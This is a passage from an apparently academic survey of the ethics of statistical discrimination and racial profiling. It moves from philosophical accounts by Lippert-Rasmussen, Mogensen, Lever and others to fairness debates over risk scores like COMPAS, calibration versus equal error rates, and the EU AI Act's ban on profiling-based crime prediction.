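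That is less obvious than they suggest. Anyone who knew about the threat would want her to go through with the robbery, whatever her motive. The voter is a harder case for Lippert-Rasmussen, because the vote does no good that could count in its favour.

Even if Slavny and Parr are right, their examples involve prejudice. They think the wrong lies in the discriminator's reasons, but an officer engaged in unalloyed profiling would search B more if the figures were reversed. He might still give too little weight to the innocent people in A, but he need not. So their objection may undermine the harm-based account, but it doesn't show that relying on true statistics is wrong.

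### Whether profiling is unjust in itself

Mogensen wants to explain why profiling would be wrong even if the police kept it secret. Secret profiling would send no insulting public message, and people could not resent a policy they did not know about. It would still subject innocent people in A to more searches, but Mogensen doubts that this explains the objection. He imagines a new law requiring drivers to signal when they change lanes, in a place where police use minor traffic offences as a pretext for stops. He thinks most people would object less strongly to this law than to profiling, even if it led police to stop black drivers more often.

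Lippert-Rasmussen's explanation starts from a principle of fairness that draws on Miller's account of desert. The principle is that it is pro tanto wrong to treat someone worse because of a judgement about what she merits if that judgement rests on a trait and she is responsible neither for having the trait nor for its use against her. Racial profiling violates this principle, but using a witness's description of a South Asian mugger need not, because a suspect who turns out to be the mugger is responsible for the police looking for a South Asian man.

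Mogensen's principle does not condemn all statistical discrimination. It allows airport staff to pick out passengers who pay in cash, check in no luggage and make short trips to cities known for drugs, since those passengers chose to do these things. Mogensen disagrees with Lippert-Rasmussen about traits that people do not choose. He thinks an insurer treats a man slightly unfairly by charging him more because men drive more dangerously, even if the practice is justified overall. On the 2007 thesis, relying on the statistic would not make the higher charge unfair at all.

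Mogensen supports his view of the insurance case mainly by saying that something about it seems unfair. Some people will agree, and the European Union has banned pricing car insurance by sex since the end of 2012. But he gives people who see no unfairness there little reason to change their minds, so he offers a rival to the 2007 thesis more than a refutation of it.

The principle also probably does not cover the police in the example. Mogensen treats judging that someone is involved in crime as a judgement about merit. But these officers think that any given person in A is 98% likely to be innocent. They search her to find out whether she is, and need not believe that she deserves to be searched. A similar problem affects an objection by Alexandra Lloyd (2021), which Lippert-Rasmussen discusses in *Suspecting, Blaming, and Profiling*. Lloyd argues that profiling typically involves suspicion,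 that suspicion involves blame, and that blame requires a full and justified belief that the person has done something blameworthy. Nobody could justifiably believe this about a person in A. But nobody could justifiably believe it about the airport passengers either if only 2% of them carried drugs, so the objection is not specifically about race or group membership.

Mogensen admits that the unfairness his first principle identifies is usually minor. To explain why profiling black Americans is a serious wrong, he adds that we have more reason to avoid an act when it belongs to a pattern of similar acts that together do something terrible. In a thought experiment he adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, many torturers each turn a dial so slightly that the victim feels no difference, but together they cause agony. He argues that racial oppression is such a pattern, and that profiling black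 people belongs to it, whereas looking for a white serial killer does not.

This is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's point about sets of acts, and either view can explain why searching A is worse if A is an oppressed group. If the searches are secret and harm nobody, Mogensen would still count them as part of the oppression, but on the harm-based account there would be nothing wrong with them.

### Lever on police practice

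Lever places Lippert-Rasmussen in the literature on statistical discrimination, which she contrasts with work on how associating black people with crime sustains racial inequality. She thinks both approaches are needed, but that the statistical one typically reveals little about how profiling itself helps sustain racial injustice. In a 2005 reply to Risse and Zeckhauser, which Mogensen quotes, she argued that profiling "publicly links black people with a tendency to crime" and so is likely to worsen the harms of racism.

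None of this contradicts "Nothing Personal". Lever says outright that nobody can object to profiling merely because it discriminates statistically, since people constantly generalise and are usually right to. She looks for the problem in the particular generalisation and how police use it. For instance, Risse and Zeckhauser point out that white Americans did not object when police looked for a white man during the 2002 Washington sniper attacks. Lever replies that serial killers are rare and that police normally search for one only after at least one murder, so these searches give police very limited permission to use race.

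Lever compares this with a more ordinary offence. Suppose white people were much more likely than others to drive drunk, and police began stopping white drivers as they left pubs. Lever expects that people would protest, demand evidence and complain about the effect on otherwise blameless people. Some of the protesters might be hypocrites, but she thinks they would have a point. The policy would threaten many people with a stop while they were doing something ordinary. The police would also stop so few of them that the profile could not explain why they had picked those drivers and not others. Their choice might depend on an old car, a driver's foreign appearance or prejudice.

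The same problem arises in group A. The 2% figure gives officers a reason to search people from A, but no basis for choosing which 1,000 of the 10,000 to stop. If they choose by instinct, true statistics explain only part of what they do, and it becomes hard to believe the assumption that they act without prejudice. Drawing names at random would solve this, but officers on the street choose whom to stop as they go.

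## An algorithm that scores people by risk

Unlike the police's 2% figure, a predictive model can combine many facts about each person, and so distinguish between members of the same group. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* (Lippert-Rasmussen 2024) describes one such model, COMPAS, which American courts use. It scores an offender from 1 to 10 on how likely he is to reoffend compared with other offenders, using facts about his job, housing, personality and criminal record, but not his race. Courts are generally less willing to grant bail or parole to people with high scores, and more willing to give them long sentences.

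### Generalising by design

Developers train such a model on records of past defendants, including whether police arrested each of them again. A training algorithm adjusts the weight given to each fact about a defendant until the model's predictions fit the records, and the developers then test it on other records. A new defendant's score depends on what happened to earlier defendants who resembled him. If about 60 in 100 of them were arrested again, his estimated risk will be about 60%. A model that leaves out race still generalises about groups, though the groups are different.

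Anyone who thinks it is always wrong to judge people by group generalisations must therefore object to every model of this kind. Binns (2017) presents this as a challenge to the whole field in *Fairness in Machine Learning*. He writes that if discrimination is wrong because it fails to treat people as individuals, algorithmic systems fail "by design", since two people with the same attributes get the same output.

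Binns reports two replies. One is that the objection is too broad, since it applies to generalisations about smokers as well as about race or sex. The other is Schauer's point that supposedly individual assessments, such as job tests, generalise too. Binns concludes that if these replies succeed, complaints about generalisation may really be complaints about imprecision. Whether a model is acceptable would then depend on who is misjudged, how many people are misjudged and what it would take to do better.

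A consistent human judge would treat two defendants alike if she knew the same things about both, so it is weak evidence against a model that it gives two people with the same attributes the same score. A model also does not automatically fail Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 test, which requires only that all relevant information reasonably available be used. A court would fail the test if it followed the score and ignored something important that the model left out, such as an injury that makes another burglary almost impossible.

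Some computer scientists have proposed a standard called "individual fairness", which requires a model to treat people alike if they are similar in the respects that matter for the decision. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that this standard doesn't avoid the challenge, because the model still scores each person based on a group of earlier people with similar features, though the group is smaller.

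Both of Binns's papers cite Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 book rather than "Nothing Personal". The 2017 paper cites the book for the view that reliance on generalisations makes discrimination wrong, then cites it again among the critics of that view. The second citation fits Lippert-Rasmussen's position much better.

### How the errors fall

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased because its false positive rate was higher for black offenders than for white ones. Others replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same probability of reoffending in both groups. A score can be calibrated in this sense and still have different false positive rates for the two groups.

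Suppose an algorithm scores people as high risk or low risk. Groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and the base rate of reoffending is 50% in A and 30% in B. In both groups, 60% of the people labeled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labeled low risk.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffend | 450 | 150 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 300 | 100 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 50 | 150 |
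| Low risk, do not reoffend | 200 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 60% (300 of 500) | 14% (100 of 700) |

The score is calibrated, yet a person who will not reoffend is about four times as likely to get the high-risk label in A as in B. Reoffenders benefit from the opposite error more often in B, where half get the low-risk label, than in A, where a tenth do.

Setting the labels better would not remove the problem. Among high-risk people in each group, two do not reoffend for every three who do. If the score caught 60% of reoffenders in each group, it would correctly flag 300 people in A and 180 in B, and wrongly flag 200 in A and 120 in B. Those false positives are 40% of A's non-reoffenders but only 17% of B's. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, give the general result that when base rates differ, an imperfect predictor cannot be calibrated and also have equal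 false positive and false negative rates across groups.

A court could lower A's false positive rate to 14% by relabelling about 570 of its high-risk people, chosen at random, as low risk. This would help about 230 people who were not going to reoffend, but also about 340 who were. People labelled low risk would then have a 48% chance of reoffending in A and still 20% in B.

If the 2007 thesis is right, the score is not wrong merely because it relies on what other people did. But the thesis doesn't settle whether a court may accept false positive rates of 60% and 14%, because people who see nothing wrong with generalising can still disagree about how to share errors. The thesis does remove one objection to relabelling people as a remedy. The court has to look at group membership to decide whom to relabel, so anyone who thinks generalising in this way is always wrong must oppose the relabelling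 as well.

On Lippert-Rasmussen's harm-based account, the answer would depend on how long the 300 people in A spend in jail as a result of their labels, what crimes the relabelled people commit, and how badly off everyone affected already is. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan similarly argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best a "nebulous relationship" with what happens to people, and that one has to examine the organisations using it.

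The group that bears the burden may also get the benefits, as with police searches. Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, discuss Chicago's traffic cameras, which do not distinguish drivers by race. In 2020, households in mostly black postcodes got tickets at more than three times the rate of households in mostly white ones. But in 2017, black Chicagoans were twice as likely as white Chicagoans to die in a traffic accident. If the cameras prevent deaths, removing them to equalise ticket rates might harm the black Chicagoans it was meant to help.

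### Where the base rates come from

Binns thinks the right measure depends partly on why the groups differ. In his 2020 paper, he links calibration to the assumption that the difference is benign, perhaps because it reflects people's own choices, and he links equal false positive rates to the assumption that it reflects unjust social structures. In 2017 he quoted a line from Lippert-Rasmussen's book, "Statistical facts are often facts about how we choose to act". The line recalls the 2006 objection to majorities who cite crime figures that their own injustice has caused.

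This is a good reason not to treat the base rate as a fact of nature, but it doesn't settle how to distribute the errors. The 340 extra reoffenders would have victims whatever caused the 50%. Binns himself wrote in 2017 that the history might not directly determine which measure to use.

A related complaint is that scores like COMPAS compound injustice, because they disadvantage people based on information that reflects earlier unjust disadvantage. Lippert-Rasmussen assesses this complaint in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* and argues that a supposed duty not to compound injustice gets some of its appeal from a different duty, which he calls the proportionality duty.

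Patty and Penn note that research on algorithmic fairness usually takes people's traits as given, but a score can be self-fulfilling, just as an employer's expectations can. If people in A lose their jobs because of a high-risk label, and unemployment leads some of them back to crime, then the score helps to produce the 50%. Calibration would not reveal this, because the score would be equally well calibrated whether it only predicted the crimes or also helped cause them.

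### What the public thinks

*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people in the United States. Of these, 598 read about an algorithm used in hiring and 595 about one used in bail decisions. Some read that the algorithm treated similar people alike, some that it favoured members of historically marginalised groups over otherwise similar people, and some that it favoured members of historically privileged groups. A control group read nothing about whom the algorithm favoured. All participants rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how far they trusted and supported it.

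On average, participants preferred an algorithm that treated similar people alike to one that favoured either the privileged or the marginalised, for both hiring and bail. Favouring the privileged was the least popular option in hiring. In the bail experiment, participants rated favouring the marginalised as poorly as favouring the privileged, although non-white participants rated favouring the marginalised higher than white participants did.

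These results are weak evidence about whether people accept accurate generalisations, because the algorithm that favoured the privileged ranked them above people with similar qualifications or criminal records, and nothing in its description indicated that group membership predicted anything. The results are more relevant to the remedy, because relabelling people in A also means treating them better than similar people in B. Lima and colleagues mention earlier research in which people preferred bail algorithms with equal false positive rates. So the public may like equal error rates but dislike the group-based treatment needed to achieve them.

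### Coins and people

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that most statistical measures of fairness are not requirements of fairness. In his example, each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. This does not seem to treat anyone unfairly.

Suppose the people are divided between two rooms. In the first, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In the second, the chances are 60% and 40%. The base rate is 50% in both rooms, but the false positive rate is 10% in the first and 40% in the second. Hedden found that a case of this kind violated ten of the eleven measures he examined, all except calibration.

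Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example leaves out what makes real predictions troubling. We can find a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but a court can't release the same defendant a thousand times. It has to use data about other people, which is more like tossing a thousand different coins once each.

They think this difference matters morally. They compare an insurer whose model is trained only on a customer's own driving with one whose model also uses the records of other people of her age and sex. They argue that using the second model infringes her right to be treated as an individual and is therefore pro tanto wrong. It may still be justified overall, but part of the justification might be that the harm of mistaken predictions is shared proportionately between groups. Fairness could then require a measure such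 as equal error rates for predictions about people, even if it doesn't for predictions about coins.

This conflicts with the 2007 thesis, though Viganò and colleagues cite Lippert-Rasmussen's 2011 paper and 2014 book instead. The 2011 paper fits their argument poorly. Other drivers' records are relevant to a customer's risk, so an insurer who had them and ignored them would fail to treat her as an individual by Lippert-Rasmussen's definition.

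Viganò and colleagues also say that some participants in a 2018 interview study accepted predictions from a person's own past but objected to using information about others. This distinction is hard to maintain. A driver's three accidents help an insurer predict her risk next year only if drivers' habits tend to persist, and the insurer learns that mostly from other drivers. It is also hard to believe that a doctor wrongs a patient even slightly by estimating her cancer risk from other patients' records. Viganò and colleagues could reply that the doctor's purpose outweighs the wrong, but the patient doesn't seem to have any complaint.

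Still, their logical point against Hedden holds. One fair case with unequal error rates shows that fairness does not always require equal rates, but it may still require them in other cases.

### Hinsch's tests

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, the German philosopher Wilfried Hinsch argues that it is not wrong in itself to predict what a person will do from how other people behave. He holds that all knowledge of a person draws on what similar people do. He adds that "Don't judge me by my group" leads to "Don't judge me by my past", and that neither can be a strict rule of fairness. In his view, profiling is wrongful discrimination when it is part of a social practice that puts unreasonable burdens on people. A burden is unreasonable if the practice's benefits cannot justify it when the interests of those made worse off get at least equal weight.

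That is close to Lippert-Rasmussen's position, but Hinsch objects to the emphasis on socially salient groups in Lippert-Rasmussen's 2006 work. A model may single out people who unknowingly share an obscure combination of traits. Lippert-Rasmussen could still call their treatment unjust, as he does when insurers use genetic information.

Hinsch also sketches a fairness index for profiles. The index is the share of people with the predicted trait whom the profile catches, minus the share of people without it whom the profile flags. Hinsch weights the first share by how much it matters to catch people, and thinks the weight should be lower for punishment, where wrongly flagging people is especially bad, than for protecting children from abuse. With equal weights, the risk score has an index of 0.42, because it catches 75% of reoffenders and flags 33% of everyone else. But the index would be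 the same however the 400 false positives were divided between A and B, so it can't settle the dispute over COMPAS.

Hinsch (2026), in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, does compare groups. He now holds that procedural fairness has a single formal criterion, equal predictive values across groups. The risk score meets it, since in both groups a high-risk label is right 60% of the time and a low-risk label 80%. Distributive justice adds two requirements, that the burdens on individuals be proportionate and that they fit a just overall distribution of benefits and burdens. The gap in false positive rates could matter under either requirement, but would not by itself make the procedure unfair.

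Hinsch also opposes the common policy of keeping traits such as sex and race out of models. The policy achieves little because a large dataset contains so many proxies for these traits, and it can hurt the people it is meant to protect. For example, women cause fewer car accidents on average but pay the same premiums as men when insurers have to ignore sex.

### Lippert-Rasmussen on calibration

Lippert-Rasmussen disagrees that fairness requires calibration. His 2024 argument, which also appears in his chapter *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, starts from ordinary hiring. Suppose past sexism has left men more likely than women to be qualified for certain jobs. A man who receives a positive assessment is then more likely to be qualified than a woman who receives the same one. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks fairness gives no reason to correct this, and that many people would agree.

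The employer who collected references shows why. Her references had the same error rates in both groups but were not calibrated, since applicants with good references had a 91% chance of staying if they were from group A and a 95% chance if they were from group B. To make her assessments calibrated, she would have to rate applicants from A lower than applicants from B with equally good references. According to the 2007 thesis, this would not be wrong merely because it relied on group statistics, but it is hard to believe that fairness requires it. The example is also a problem for Hinsch's 2026 criterion, which the employer fails if she treats equally good references alike.

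Lippert-Rasmussen sets out three claims that cannot all be true: that lack of calibration is not unfair bias in hiring, that it is unfair bias in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect. He is confident that views about algorithms should match views about ordinary hiring, but less sure how to resolve the conflict. He leans towards allowing uncalibrated scores in some cases where base rates differ. He says that perhaps neither calibration nor equal false positive rates defines fairness, and he doesn't conclude that courts should equalise those rates instead.

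Someone who wants calibrated scores in court could argue that sentencing is unlike hiring, because a prisoner cannot leave, while a rejected applicant can try another employer. They could add that a judge who gives two people the same sentence for the same score may be jailing one of them on a much weaker prediction. But that difference seems to concern how much is at stake, and they would need a further argument to show that it changes what counts as bias.

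Loi and Heitz argue that a lack of calibration is discriminatory when it leaves one group worse off, as in their example of a recommendation system, but not when no group loses by it. In one of their illustrations, 100 people have a risk score of 80%. Of the 81 men, 80 reoffend, and none of the 19 women do, so the score is accurate for the 100 people as a whole but far too high for the women. Loi and Heitz take their definition of wrongful discrimination from Lippert-Rasmussen's 2014 book, and cite "Nothing Personal" only for the idea of socially salient groups.

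### The European ban on predicting crime by profiling

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban has applied since February 2025. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. According to Recital 42, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, people should always be judged on their "actual behaviour", in line with the presumption of innocence. Traits such as nationality, place of birth, debt and type of car should not be enough to judge them on.

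If the recital were a general principle, it would conflict with the 2007 thesis, since an insurer who charges a driver more because she is young is not judging her on her actual behaviour. But the ban covers only crime prediction based solely on profiling or personality assessment. Someone who accepts the thesis could still support the ban because false suspicion by the state does serious harm, or because the presumption of innocence matters independently of any objection to statistics.

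The ban also doesn't follow the line that Viganò and colleagues draw. In EU law, "profiling" includes automated analysis of a person's own behaviour and movements, so a system could fall under the ban even if it used no data about anyone else. The Act classes police tools that assess the risk of reoffending on a broader basis as high-risk and allows them under conditions, which include checking the data for bias. It has no rule on whether false positive rates must be equal.
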